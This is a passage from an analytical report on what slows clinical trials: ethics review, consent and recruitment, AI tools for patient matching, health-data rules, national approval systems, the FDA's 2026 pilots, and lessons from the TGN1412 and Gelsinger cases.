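But these sites were not assigned to one kind of committee at random. If ethics approval alone explained the difference, the advantage should have shrunk by the time the first participant enrolled, because many sites with early approval would still have been waiting for a contract. The gap barely changed, from 87 days for approval to 88 for the first participant, so sites with central review were probably quicker at other tasks too. Private practices, for example, usually have no committee of their own, and in the Tufts figures they sign contracts much sooner than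 academic hospitals. Single review would probably save a university hospital less than 88 days.

Changes over time give somewhat better evidence. The typical approval time in the heart trials fell from 149 days for those that started in 2004–2007 to 105 for those that started in 2008–2012. The median for local committees rose from 161 days to 181, while the median for central committees fell from 92 to 71. The share of sites using central committees grew from 20% to 59%. Most of the improvement therefore came with the move to central review, although the later trials differed in other ways, such as enrolling more patients outside the hospital.

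Even under single review, a hospital must agree to rely on the outside committee, add its own contact details and injury policy to the consent form, and check that the trial complies with state law. Standard agreements reduce this work, and HHS plans to expand one called SMART IRB. Because one committee reviews the whole trial, any delay or overlooked danger affects every hospital taking part.

The FDA could save time without a new rule by having sponsors start ethics review earlier. In a pilot program for first trials in humans, outside research institutions would help sponsors run ethics review and prepare trial sites while the sponsors are still working on their investigational new drug (IND) applications, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The agency formally announced the pilot in September 2026 (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*).

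### The cost of delay in lives

In *A method to estimate the cost in lives of ethics board review of biomedical research* (2011), Simon Whitney, a physician and ethicist, and Carl Schneider, a law professor, propose a way to estimate how many deaths ethics review causes by delaying treatments. They use the number of lives a treatment saves each year to calculate how many people it would have saved during the delay.

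Whitney returned to the argument in the book *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023). One of its examples is ISIS-2, a 1980s trial of emergency treatment for heart attacks. Researchers gave 17,187 patients aspirin, the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase, both or neither. Within five weeks, 13.2% of the patients who received neither had died of heart attacks or other vascular causes, compared with 8.0% of those who received both. British doctors could enroll patients after a brief explanation, but American hospitals required a detailed written consent form and enrolled patients much more slowly. Critics put the resulting delay at about six months.

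The difference in deaths is 52 per 1,000 patients. If an earlier result had led doctors to give both drugs to an additional 100,000 patients over those six months, about 5,200 more of them would have lived. On the same assumption, even a one-month delay, about as long as ethics approval held up half the sites in the later heart trials, would have led to almost 900 more deaths.

The calculation shows how many lives can be lost to a short delay when a treatment is cheap, effective and meant for a common emergency. It does not give the average harm from ethics review delays, because ISIS-2 was an exceptional success. Most drugs that enter trials never reach patients, and an average would have to include these failures, for which a delay causes no deaths and may even spare some participants harm. Doctors also take years to adopt new treatments, so a result that comes six months earlier does not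 immediately reach everyone who could benefit.

The delay in ISIS-2 also came mainly from how hospitals obtained consent, and only partly from the time committees took to decide. A faster committee that demanded the same long consent form would not have helped much. Critics can fairly blame ethics review for the form, since committees insist on such forms, but asking less of patients is a different reform from speeding up committee decisions.

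A fairer estimate for a new drug would multiply four numbers: the months that review actually adds before the result, the lives the treatment saves per month, the chance that it works, and the share of patients who would receive it. If a drug has a one in ten chance of saving 500 lives a month, each month of delay means 50 fewer lives saved on average, before allowing for slow adoption. Only the avoidable part of the delay should count against the present system, because critics who want faster review would still keep some review.

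### The harms that review prevents

The people ethics committees have protected are hard to count, because when a committee lowers a dose or refuses a trial, nobody learns who would otherwise have been hurt. But deaths in approved trials are visible, and they can look like evidence both that review is necessary and that it doesn't work.

Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old, died in 2001 after inhaling the chemical hexamethonium in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. An ethics committee had approved the study. Federal investigators criticized both the researcher and the committee for overlooking decades-old published evidence that the chemical could damage the lungs. A more careful review might have saved Roche's life, but it would probably have taken longer.

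The federal government then suspended almost all the human research it funded at Johns Hopkins. The suspension was brief, but it delayed many studies unrelated to asthma. Review that prevents such a death may therefore also save other researchers time. It may also help trials find volunteers, who have to trust that someone without a stake in the result has looked at the risks. Defenders of review often make this argument about trust, but it is hard to test because nearly all trials have a committee, which leaves few trials without one for comparison.

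The US government has not measured the benefits of committee review well either. In *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called on the agencies that oversee committees to examine ways to measure how well committees protect participants. Until such a measure exists, critics can quantify some of the drawbacks of review, but defenders have no comparable figure for its benefits. The lack of a figure leaves the size of the benefits uncertain and is not evidence that they are small.

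Removing duplicate reviews is easier to justify than weakening review. A 50th committee reading the same protocol may notice something the others missed, but it will probably add less protection than the first. If one competent committee reviews the trial thoroughly, patients can get a treatment sooner while participants keep most of the protection.

### What AI could speed up

AI systems can already write and compare long documents, so an investigator could use one to draft an application or check that the consent form lists every risk in the protocol. Committee staff could use one to find missing documents. *Chat-IRB?* (Porsdam Mann et al., 2025) proposes language models built for ethics review. A committee could give such a model its policies and past decisions, then use it to screen applications and point out inconsistent judgments, while people continued to make the decisions. The paper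 reports no measured time savings. A useful test would count the serious risks the software misses as well as the hours it saves, since a reviewer who trusts an incomplete summary may not look for what it leaves out.

Experience with earlier software suggests caution. In Harper and colleagues' survey, only 19% of respondents said that their start-up technology saved a lot of time. Another 52% reported small savings, 23% reported none, and 7% said they lost time. These tools mostly tracked documents and tasks, whereas modern AI can do far more of the work itself. Reorganizing the work can also help, even without AI. *Leveraging retooled clinical research infrastructure for Clinical Research Management System implementation* describes a large academic center that moved trial budget entry from individual study teams to a central office. In a pilot with 40 studies, the step took 10 fewer days,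 a 48% reduction.

Some waits would remain even if AI could prepare a perfect application in a minute. If a committee meets once a month, an application that arrives at a random time waits two weeks on average for a vote. Weekly meetings cut that to a few days, but the hospital has to find members who have the time. AI might also draft a contract quickly, but someone at the hospital and someone at the company must still accept responsibility for its terms on injuries and payment.

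Most of the present delay, however, does not come from meetings and signatures. The fastest tenth of sites in the heart trials obtained ethics approval in about 34 days and signed contracts in about 31, while the typical site took around four times as long. The fast sites also had committees and lawyers, and they did this long before modern AI. AI could help slower hospitals catch up if they lack the staff to prepare documents and answer questions. It would help less at a hospital that won't begin the ethics review until the contract is signed.

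## Consent, recruitment and the use of patient data

After a hospital opens a trial, it still needs eligible patients who agree to take part. Most patients who don't join trials are never asked for consent, because they are ineligible or nobody invites them. Relaxing consent rules would therefore speed up ordinary recruitment less than one might expect. Consent requirements can do more harm to research on health records, where leaving out patients who don't consent distorts the results. Some experiments are unacceptable even with full consent.

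### How investigators obtain consent

Consent is valid only if the person is capable of deciding, has been informed, understands the information and agrees freely. US rules require investigators to explain the study's purpose, duration, risks, possible benefits and alternatives, and to identify which procedures are experimental. Investigators must also tell participants that they can refuse or leave at any time without losing care they are entitled to.

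A doctor or research nurse goes through a written consent form with the patient and answers questions. The patient signs before having any test that serves only the trial. If researchers later discover a new risk, they have to tell participants, who can then reconsider. For a child, the parents give permission, and investigators usually also ask for the child's agreement if the child is old enough. The consent conversation typically takes 60 to 90 minutes, in clinics where a patient normally gets 15 to 20, according to *From matching to facilitation* (Yaacov, Levi and Peled, 2026). It is an opinion paper by cancer specialists who recruit patients and build AI tools for recruitment.

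Patients can sign a consent form without understanding it. In a 2015 meta-analysis by Tam and colleagues, only about half of trial participants understood randomization, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. Some patients believe their doctor has picked the treatment that suits them best.

### Why trials miss their enrollment targets

Of 379 trials in the library of Britain's public funder of health research, 37% recruited fewer participants than planned, according to *What statistical methods are more appropriate for predicting recruitment*. Earlier reviews of publicly funded British trials put the share at 44% and 69%. *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials* covers 347 trials that ethics committees in four countries approved in 2016. Researchers stopped 31.1% of them early, mostly because of poor recruitment, though this happened less often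 in industry trials. Slow recruitment also delays trials that finish. Only about one in five of the 2,542 surgical trials in *Analysis of Rates of Completion, Delays, and Participant Recruitment* finished on schedule, and the median delay was 12.2 months.

HHS writes that fewer than 5% of cancer patients receive treatment in a trial, although more than 70% are willing to take part. Other estimates show a smaller gap. HealthDay's *Patient Enrollment in Cancer Treatment Trials About 7 Percent* (2024) reports a national study that found 7.1% enrollment in treatment trials, ranging from 4.1% at community programs to 21.6% at comprehensive centers designated by the National Cancer Institute. A meta-analysis of 35 studies, summarized by HealthDay (2020), found that 55% of patients who were offered a trial accepted, so some patients who like the idea of research may still turn down a particular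 trial.

In Fred Hutch's *One in five people with cancer participate in medical research studies* (2024), Mark Fleury, the national study's senior author, takes the high participation rate at designated centers as a sign that more patients join studies when they are offered the chance. That probably explains part of the rate, but some patients also travel to these centers because they want to join a trial.

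In *Investigating potential disparities in clinical trial eligibility and enrollment*, Patel, Shah and colleagues (2023) show where patients drop out. They checked the records of every new patient with a digestive or head and neck cancer at the University of Michigan's cancer center in 2016 against the 41 trials open to them.

| Stage | Patients | Share of all patients |
|---|---|---|
| New patients | 1,446 | 100% |
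| Eligible for a trial | 305 | 21% |
| Offer on record | 154 | 11% |
| Enrolled | 90 | 6% |

Of the 1,356 patients who didn't enroll, 84% were ineligible, 11% were eligible but had no offer on record, and fewer than 5% had an offer and did not join. Doctors may not have recorded every declined offer, but even if all the eligible patients without a recorded offer had refused one, refusals would account for only 16% of the 1,356.

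Refusals still reduce enrollment. If every patient who was offered a place had accepted, enrollment would have risen from 90 to 154. If doctors had instead offered a place to every eligible patient, and the same share had accepted, it would have risen to about 178. The second figure is probably too high, because doctors may make offers mainly to patients they expect to accept.

Sponsors, rather than ethics committees, write most of the eligibility criteria. Some criteria protect patients, such as a requirement for healthy kidneys when a drug can damage them. Others keep participants similar so that the results are easier to interpret. In *Oncologist-Reported Barriers and Facilitators to Offering Cancer Clinical Trials to Their Patients*, trials came up in only 6 of 50 consultations, and strict criteria were the barrier the researchers confirmed most often. *Understanding recruitment challenges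 in Swiss oncology trials* describes a patient who had signed up for a study but could not join because surgeons had removed only three lymph nodes, too few for the protocol. Looser criteria would let more people in, but the results would vary more and there would sometimes be more side effects.

Distance and money keep other patients out of trials. HHS notes that many hospitals where patients get their main treatment don't offer trials. Participants may also face copayments or unexpected taxes on compensation, and some risk losing Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. In *Association of Remote Technology Use and Other Decentralization Tools* (Adams, Long and Fleury, 2022), 1,183 cancer patients and survivors said they would be more likely to join a trial if they could do more of it remotely. The law can also make it harder for sponsors to pay participants' expenses,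 and 128 organizations have asked HHS for a safe harbor, or legal protection, for sponsors that do (Jeffries, 2026, *The clinical trial problem 128 groups want HHS to fix*).

Doctors also have little reason to offer patients a place in a trial. They have to find a suitable trial, explain it and coordinate the referral, and HHS notes that nobody reimburses them adequately for this work.

### AI matching and simpler consent forms

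AI can take over the search for eligible patients. Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds* describes a study that randomly divided 4,476 patients between manual screening and an AI tool that read their records, with a quick check by staff. In the same period, the AI group had 458 eligible patients, of whom 35 enrolled, while the manual group had 284, of whom 19 enrolled. The lead author concluded that AI could almost halve enrollment time. The numbers are small, and three of the researchers own shares in the company AIwithCare. In both groups, more than 90% of eligible patients did not enroll.

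A larger trial found no effect. Mazor, Farhat and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression*, studied 20,707 cancer patients at a single center. When AI detected from scan reports that a patient's cancer was progressing and a change of treatment was likely, it sent the oncologist a list of trials that matched the tumor's genes. Enrollment was 2.20% among these patients and 2.03% in the control group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

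The results may differ because of what happened after the match. Staff telephoned patients in the heart failure study, while the cancer trial relied on a busy oncologist to act on a message. In an earlier pilot by Kehl and colleagues, the team contacted the oncologists of 74 patients whom AI had helped identify, but only 10 of the patients had a consultation about a trial and 5 enrolled. The team did not contact the oncologists of some other patients, often because the patient had already decided to continue the current treatment or because the trial was full.

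AI does not always save time on screening either. In a randomized study described in Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials*, staff reviewed the records of 355 patients with or without a language model. The model raised accuracy from 71.1% to 76.5%, but a review took more than 37 minutes either way. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer system, TrialGPT 2.0 from the US National Institutes of Health, cut clinicians' screening time by 55%. In a six-month test with a hospital's cancer specialists, covering only 27 patients, the system contributed 69% of the trials the specialists finally recommended. Patients who receive a recommendation still have to agree, pass the final checks and find an open place.

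If AI halved the typical enrollment time of 16.3 months in three successive trials, a drug could reach patients about two years earlier. Perrigo (2026), in *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma*, reports a larger claim by the company Formation Bio, which says it can save up to half of a trial's total time by using AI for recruitment and other administrative work. But trials compete for patients. If every sponsor used the same software to find the same people, overall recruitment would speed up only to the extent that the software found patients no trial would otherwise have reached.

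Simplifying the consent form does much less. *Strategies to improve recruitment to randomised trials* (Parker, Mongelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 91 experiments that tested recruitment methods inside real trials. The table shows the change in the share of people who joined.

| Change | Effect (percentage points) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Leaflet improved through tests with readers | 0 | High |
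| Shorter leaflet | 0 | Moderate |
| Digital information added to a paper leaflet | 0 | High |
| Digital information instead of a paper leaflet | +13 | Moderate |
| Telephone reminder after no reply | +6 | High |
| Payment | +5 | Low |
| Participants know which treatment they get | +10 | High |

The large effect of replacing paper with digital information was measured in only 229 people, and the true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 26 points. Letting participants know their treatment clearly helps recruitment, but it can bias the results, because people who know they are taking the new drug may report feeling better. Hiding the treatment avoids this bias but makes recruitment harder, a difficulty that comes from the requirements for evidence and has little to do with consent.

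These results seem to contradict ISIS-2, the heart attack trial in which long American consent forms slowed enrollment. Urgency probably explains the difference, since a patient having a heart attack has minutes to decide, while someone who gets a leaflet about a non-urgent trial can read it at home. The experiments also measured how many people joined rather than how much staff time each conversation took. Yaacov and colleagues suggest that AI could prepare patients with plain summaries and visit schedules, which might leave nurses time to approach more people.

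### Health records and stored tissue

AI models of human biology need data from people, and hospitals already hold a lot of it. Whether researchers must ask each patient for consent again depends on the country and on how easily someone could identify the patient from the data.

In the United States, the privacy rule under HIPAA, the health insurance law of 1996, covers hospitals, doctors and insurers. They can share records for research without a patient's permission after removing 18 kinds of identifiers, such as names and exact dates, or after an expert finds that the risk of identification is very small. They can also share data that keep dates and towns if the recipient signs an agreement. Dates matter for AI because a model that predicts how a disease develops needs data on when events happened. For identifiable records, a committee can waive the permission requirement when the privacy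 risk is minimal and the research would otherwise be impracticable.

Under the Common Rule, research on leftover tissue samples does not count as research on a person if the researchers cannot readily identify the donor, so it needs no consent. In 2015 the government proposed requiring consent for nearly all such research, but it dropped the idea from the 2017 revision after researchers objected.

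The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing health and genetic data, with exceptions. One exception is explicit consent, and another is scientific research based on EU or national law, with safeguards. Because national laws differ, a hospital in one country may be able to share records that a hospital in another could share only with consent. If names are replaced with codes, the GDPR still applies to the data for anyone who can reasonably link the codes back to people.

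The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, should reduce these differences. Under the regulation as adopted, most of its provisions on research use apply from March 2029, and those on genomic data from 2031. Researchers and companies will apply to a national body for a permit to use data, including to train and test algorithms. They will analyze the data in a secure computing environment and may take out only anonymous results. They won't need patients' consent, but patients can opt out, subject to exceptions in national law. The national body has three months to decide on a complete application and can extend that by three, after which the hospital holding the data normally has up to three months to supply it. A research team whose AI system could analyze the data in a day could therefore wait nine months to get access to it.

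Requiring consent can also distort a dataset. Tu and colleagues (2004) described a Canadian stroke registry that at first included only patients who consented. Even after improvements, only about half of eligible patients joined, partly because many died or left the hospital before a nurse could ask them. Of those who joined, 6.9% died in the hospital, compared with 21.7% of those who did not. An AI model trained only on the consenting patients would have put the risk of death at about half its true level of 14%.

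The distortion is hard to correct because it varies between studies. Kho and colleagues (2009) reviewed 17 studies that asked patients for permission to use their records, and found consent rates from 37% to 93%. People who agreed differed from those who did not in age, sex, income or health, but not in a consistent direction. A better model could adjust for the missing patients only if it had some information about them, and the consent requirement prevents researchers from using that information. Opt-out systems reduce the problem because people who are too ill to answer stay in the data.

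### Experiments that consent does not permit

Researchers may not withhold an effective treatment for a serious illness just to compare a new drug with a placebo. The Declaration of Helsinki allows a placebo in place of a proven treatment only for compelling scientific reasons, and only if patients face no additional risk of serious or irreversible harm. Sponsors instead compare the new drug with the existing one, or give every patient the existing drug and half of them the new one as well.

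This protection can make trials much larger. Suppose 20% of untreated patients die, an existing drug cuts deaths to 10%, and a new drug would cut them to 8%. By the usual statistical standards, a trial against placebo would need about 130 patients per group, while a trial to show that the new drug is better than the existing one would need about 3,200 per group. The larger trial's result would be more useful, though, because patients already have the existing drug.

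Researchers may not give healthy volunteers doses they expect to cause serious harm. First trials in humans usually start at a small fraction of the dose that was safe in animals, and investigators stop raising it when side effects reach a preset limit. US rules set no fixed ceiling on risk for consenting adults, and ethics committees allow deliberate infection with some diseases. Some philosophers argue that society should let informed volunteers accept greater dangers, as firefighters do. Others reply that people who need money would bear most of the risk, and that a few deaths could make the public unwilling to join any trial.

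Researchers can get some of the missing knowledge from events that nobody arranged. Doctors learned from overdose patients which blood levels of the painkiller paracetamol (acetaminophen) damage the liver. People born with an inactive PCSK9 gene have low cholesterol and little heart disease, which suggested that a drug blocking the gene's protein for life could be safe and useful. A more capable AI could search records and genomes for many more of these natural experiments. It would still have to separate the effect of a treatment from the reasons some people went without it. Natural experiments also could not test predictions far outside anything that has happened to people.

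For most drugs, the loss is modest, because a company needs to find a safe and effective dose, not a fatal one. Research on healthy organs probably loses more. Researchers are not allowed to take repeated samples from a healthy person's brain or heart to train a model of the body. Instead, they rely on tissue from surgery and deceased donors, and on recordings from epilepsy patients who already have electrodes in their brains. These sources provide better data on sick people, or on a single moment, than on how healthy organs change over time.

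### Research without individual consent

Since 1996, the FDA has allowed some emergency research without patients' consent. The exception applies only if existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory and participants could benefit directly. Researchers must also consult the community, announce the trial publicly and try to reach relatives. In RAMPART, ambulance crews treated 893 people with prolonged seizures under this exception. An injection into the muscle stopped the seizures before arrival at the hospital in 73% of patients, compared with 63% for the usual injection into a vein.

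Critics object that public meetings reach few of the people later enrolled in the trial. The trial of PolyHeme, a blood substitute, drew particular criticism because injured patients continued to receive it in hospitals that had real blood. Within 30 days, 13.4% of the PolyHeme group and 9.6% of the control group died, a difference that may have been due to chance.

An FDA rule of December 2023 lets ethics committees waive or shorten consent for minimal-risk studies that would otherwise be impracticable. The study must not harm participants' rights or welfare, and may use identifiable data only if it could not practicably do without them. Where appropriate, participants also receive information afterwards. The FDA had tolerated such waivers since 2017 and the Common Rule had long allowed them, so the 2023 rule changed less than it might seem to. It rarely helps with trials of new drugs, since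 few count as minimal-risk. Opponents of waivers worry that committees will accept mere inconvenience as proof that consent is impracticable, and that people lose a choice they would have wanted.

Researchers can also build randomization into routine care, as the RECOVERY trial did for Covid-19. In the Swedish-led TASTE trial, doctors used an existing heart registry to randomly assign 7,244 heart attack patients to have the clot sucked out of the artery or not. Patients agreed orally before the procedure and in writing afterwards. The trial cost only about $50 per patient and found that removing the clot this way did not reduce deaths. HHS plans more guidance on such trials. They are best suited to treatments already in use, so they would improve care sooner than they would bring an AI-designed drug to market.

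Ethicists disagree about how much patients need to be told when a trial compares two standard treatments. In the SUPPORT trial, researchers assigned 1,316 premature babies to lower or higher oxygen levels, both within the range that hospitals normally used. More babies died in the lower-oxygen group (19.9% compared with 16.2%), while more survivors in the higher-oxygen group developed severe eye disease (17.9% compared with 8.6%). In 2013, federal officials criticized the consent forms for failing to explain these risks properly. Defenders of the trial replied that the babies would have faced similar risks in ordinary care. Critics answered that a doctor outside the trial would have chosen the oxygen level for the individual child, and that parents deserved to know the trial would assign it at random.

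## Permission to start a trial in different countries

In the United States, a sponsor has to wait up to 30 days for the FDA before giving a new drug to its first volunteer, a short wait by international standards. Preparing the application takes much longer, more than a year on average from the first request for advice. Other countries start trials sooner mainly because they ask for less beforehand or get hospitals ready faster. A company can save months by moving its first trial abroad, but most of the ten years of clinical development come later, in trials whose results have to convince regulators wherever the company wants to sell the drug.

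### The year before the 30-day wait

A sponsor preparing an investigational new drug (IND) application can ask the FDA for advice at an optional pre-IND meeting. It may wait up to 60 days for the meeting, which covers the three technical parts of the application: the animal and laboratory tests, the manufacturing and the trial plan. According to HHS, sponsors file the IND an average of 380 days after requesting the meeting, with a range of almost 700 days. In that time they dose animals for weeks, examine the tissue and manufacture the first batches for human use. The average therefore includes biological waiting time and tests that protect volunteers, as well as work that isn't needed yet.

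HHS says some companies send the FDA more information than it needs for a first trial. Some submit more than six months of stability data, although the FDA only wants to know that the drug will stay stable for the length of the Phase 1 study. Others describe the full commercial manufacturing process or identify every impurity, even though the first trial will use a small batch made under tight control. HHS partly blames the FDA for not explaining clearly what a first trial requires. In the FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), Karim Mikhail, who heads the agency's center for biological drugs, writes that sponsors send too much because they fear a clinical hold. They also get only one meeting, and the advice given there is not binding.

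Holds are too rare to justify much extra work to avoid them. Of 1,410 first applications to the FDA's main drug center in fiscal year 2013, the agency put 125 (8.9%) on hold, according to the National Center for Health Research's *Expedited Investigational New Drug (IND) Pilot Program* (2026). More than half of those became active within a year. If a hold delays a trial by a year, a 9% chance of one adds about a month of expected delay. By comparison, HHS estimates that sponsors could save 6 to 12 months by submitting only what Phase 1 requires. But a small company may still prefer to over-prepare, because a hold can drive away investors. Thorough preparation may also be one reason holds are rare.

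### Starting a trial in other countries

In *Beyond The IND Clock*, Chew and Hauke explain that Australia reverses the American order. An ethics committee first reviews and approves the trial. The sponsor then notifies the Therapeutic Goods Administration, the national regulator, which does not review the protocol again. Some higher-risk products, such as certain cell therapies, need the regulator's approval.

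HHS reports that Australian trials can begin fewer than 70 days after the sponsor submits a final protocol, with approval in as little as 21 to 28 days and hospitals ready in 6 to 12 weeks. Twelve weeks is 84 days, so some trials must take longer. In the American heart trials that Goyal and colleagues studied, the fastest tenth of sites had permission to enroll after a median of 56 days. Those were large trials in patients, but the comparison suggests that a well-organized American site can start almost as quickly as an Australian one. Many Australian first trials take place in clinics that do little else, which probably helps. Australia also attracts small companies with a tax refund of up to 43.5% of eligible research spending, which would be reason enough for some to go there.

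China's formal review is slower than the American one. A trial may go ahead if the regulator raises no objection within 60 working days, or about 12 weeks. The review averages about 50 working days, according to an official explanation in China Daily (2025). Since September 2025, selected innovative drugs have qualified for a 30-working-day review nationwide, after an earlier pilot limited to Beijing and Shanghai. Under the draft policy described in Covington's *China Proposes to Expand 30-Day Review Pathway for Innovative Drug Trials* (2025), a drug had to be new to the world and meet one of three further conditions, such as being a national priority.

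HHS writes that Chinese applicants must commit to starting the trial within 12 weeks of filing. To meet that deadline, sponsors have to arrange contracts and ethics approval while the regulator reviews the application. American sponsors have no such deadline. HHS also states that Chinese companies get from early discovery to an IND application 50% to 70% faster than companies elsewhere. They gain that time before the regulator sees the drug, so laboratory capacity, staffing and investment probably explain more of it than the rules on human trials.

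China also allows investigator-initiated trials, in which hospital doctors test a treatment without the drug regulator's permission. Researchers often use this route for cell and gene therapies. HHS says comparable American trials might take years to start, but acknowledges that the Chinese route has drawbacks in oversight and quality control.

Britain combines ethics and regulatory review in one application. New regulations took effect in April 2026, and sponsors normally get a first answer within 30 days. The wait for hospitals is longer. In 2025, the government said setting up a trial took about 250 days and promised to reduce that to 150 by March 2026. In the European Union, a sponsor files one application for all the member states where it wants to run the trial. Authorization can take up to 106 days if reviewers ask questions. The proposed European Biotech Act, which the European Commission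 published in December 2025, would cut that to 75 days.

| Place | Regulator's review | Reported times |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 30 days | 380 days from meeting request to IND, then up to 13 months for ethics approval and contracts |
| Australia | Usually none, only notification | Under 70 days from final protocol to start |
| China | 60 working days, or 30 for selected drugs | About 50 working days for the regulator's review |
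| Britain | 30 days to a first answer | About 250 days to set up a trial, before the new rules |
| European Union | Up to 106 days | About half of trials recruiting within 200 days of applying |

The reported times do not measure the same thing. The American figures include preparation that the Australian one leaves out, and the 13 months are a weakly supported upper limit. The British and European times cover all kinds of trials, not just first ones. Mikhail's comparison of Phase 1 trials has a similar problem, because it sets "up to two years" in the United States against nine months in China. Nguyen also gives a figure of two years, in *An Express Lane To Clinical Testing?*, but for the time from the pre-IND meeting to the start of Phase 1. Other countries probably do start first trials faster, but these figures don't show by how much.

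### Operation TrialBlazer and the FDA's pilots

HHS announced Operation TrialBlazer on June 22, 2026, to bring early trials back to the United States. Most of the plan is advice, drafts and experiments rather than new law.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Web pages and a telephone line explaining what a first trial requires | In use |
| Guidance on less animal testing and on approval based on one main trial | Published as drafts |
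| Expedited IND pilot | Launched in September 2026, with participants due to be chosen by December 18 |
| Online tracker showing when the FDA has reviewed a protocol change | Planned |
| Single ethics review for company-funded trials | Under consideration |
| AI pilot for early trials | Proposed in April 2026 |

In the Expedited IND pilot, a sponsor works with a "qualified research institution", such as a university hospital or a company that runs trials for others. The institution advises on all three parts of the application, but only the FDA decides whether a trial can begin. The FDA comments on each part as it becomes ready, so the sponsor can correct a badly designed animal study before paying for the next one. According to FDA's *Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026), the 30-day review period still starts only when the application is complete, though the agency may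 clear the trial sooner.

The pilot could save more time outside the FDA than inside it, because ethics review of a draft protocol and contract negotiations would take place during the FDA's review. Wicks (2026), in *FDA’s Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus*, reports that the agency expects some of the biggest savings to come from outside its own review, which lasts 30 days and can be shortened only so far. American rules already allow this overlap, so the pilot mainly tests whether institutions will use it when someone organizes the work.

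Chew and Hauke think the plan still focuses too much on the application and too little on contracts and hospital preparation. The National Center for Health Research, a nonprofit that analyzes medical products, opposes the pilot as proposed, partly because the FDA has not shown that its 30-day review is a major barrier. It also objects that one institution could advise the sponsor and run both the trial and the ethics committee that reviews it. After the pilot, sponsors would pay these institutions directly, and an institution that wants repeat business has a reason to play down a warning sign in the animal data. The center wants the FDA to keep the advisers separate from the ethics reviewers and to see the institution's unedited assessment.

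Industry also has doubts. ACRO (2026), which represents companies that run trials, asked for clearer objectives and a workshop before the launch. Drug industry groups wanted a better explanation of the institutions' role, according to *Pharmaceutical groups raise questions about FDA's expedited IND pilot* (Eglovitch, 2026). MRCT Center (2026), a research center on international trials, warned that the pilot could add cost and complexity, and recommended judging it by total development time and participants' safety. Those measures would be better than the number of holds, because a sponsor could avoid a hold by spending another six months on preparation.

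FDA requested comments on the second pilot in *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program* (2026). The agency asked how AI could help investigators choose doses, detect side effects and decide whether a drug should move from Phase 1 to Phase 2, and how to compare AI-assisted decisions with ordinary ones. Respondents wanted clearer objectives and specific measures of success, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*. AI might save more time in choosing doses than in writing applications, because a first trial usually moves through a series of doses and has to pause at each one.

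### Why the first volunteers receive a drug one at a time

These pauses became stricter after a trial in London in March 2006. Six healthy men received TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells, and two others received a placebo. The dose was 1/500 of the amount that had seemed safe in monkeys. Investigators injected the men roughly ten minutes apart. Within 90 minutes, all six men given the drug had a violent immune reaction, and their organs began to fail. All survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

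If the investigators had waited two hours after the first injection, they would probably have harmed one man instead of six. First trials now usually start with one or two volunteers, and the rest of the group follows after a day or more if nothing goes wrong. Investigators then review the results before giving the next group a higher dose. A trial with eight dose levels, a one-day wait within each group and a week between groups includes about two months of waiting, much of it to see how the volunteers' bodies respond to the drug.

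The TGN1412 disaster also changed how researchers choose the first dose. Certain immune cells in the monkeys lacked the molecule that the drug activates in people, so harm in monkeys was a misleading basis for choosing a human dose. In 2007, European regulators advised sponsors of risky drugs to start from the lowest dose expected to have any effect in humans. Researchers in Russia later tested the same antibody, starting at a thousandth of the London dose and increasing it, and the volunteers did not have the dangerous reaction. The London trial had failed because of its dose and schedule.

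Approval by a regulator did not prevent the injuries in London or a death in Rennes, France, in 2016. In Rennes, investigators gave volunteers another dose of an experimental drug the morning after one member of their group had gone to the hospital. Australia, where the regulator usually does not review the protocol, has had no comparably well-known disaster. That is weak evidence that its system is equally safe, because such disasters are rare everywhere.

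Emanuel and colleagues (2015) examined 394 Phase 1 trials that Pfizer ran in the United States, Belgium and Singapore. Among the 11,028 people who received a study drug, they found 11 serious adverse events linked to the drugs and no deaths. If one country had 1 such event per 1,000 volunteers and another had 2, researchers would need about 23,500 volunteers in each country to detect the difference reliably. Few countries could supply that many volunteers quickly, so regulators have to judge lighter review mostly by whether it catches known kinds of mistakes.

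### Jesse Gelsinger and the cost of a failure

The suspension of research after Ellen Roche's death at Johns Hopkins was brief, but supporters of careful review argue that a death can hold back a whole field. They often cite the case of Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old who controlled a mild form of an inherited liver disorder with diet and drugs. In September 1999, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania injected him with a modified virus carrying a working copy of the faulty gene. He died four days later after a severe immune reaction. Federal investigators found that his blood ammonia had been too high for him to take part, and that the team had not properly reported side effects in earlier participants. The consent form also did not mention that monkeys had died in related experiments.

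The FDA halted the university's gene therapy trials, and some other institutions paused theirs. The agency did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until December 2017, 18 years after Gelsinger's death.

But the death explains only part of those 18 years. Researchers worldwide still started roughly a hundred gene therapy trials a year. From 2002 onward, several children in French and British trials developed leukemia after treatment for an immune disorder, which led the FDA to stop similar trials in 2003. The way the treatment inserted genes into the children's cells caused the leukemia, and better conduct at Pennsylvania would not have prevented it. Researchers also needed better viruses for delivering genes. The treatment approved in 2017 used a different type of virus from the one Gelsinger received, and concern about his reaction encouraged some laboratories to switch.

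Antibody research recovered more easily from the TGN1412 disaster. The company behind the drug became insolvent within months, but others kept developing antibodies. Doctors were already using many antibodies successfully by 2006, so investors and patients had reasons to see TGN1412 as an exception. Gene therapy had no such record in 1999. The argument about lasting damage is therefore most convincing for a new kind of treatment that has not yet helped many people. It also applies only to mistakes that review could have caught. A second committee reading the same consent form would not have known about side effects the gene therapy team had failed to report.

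### Zones and states that allow unapproved treatments

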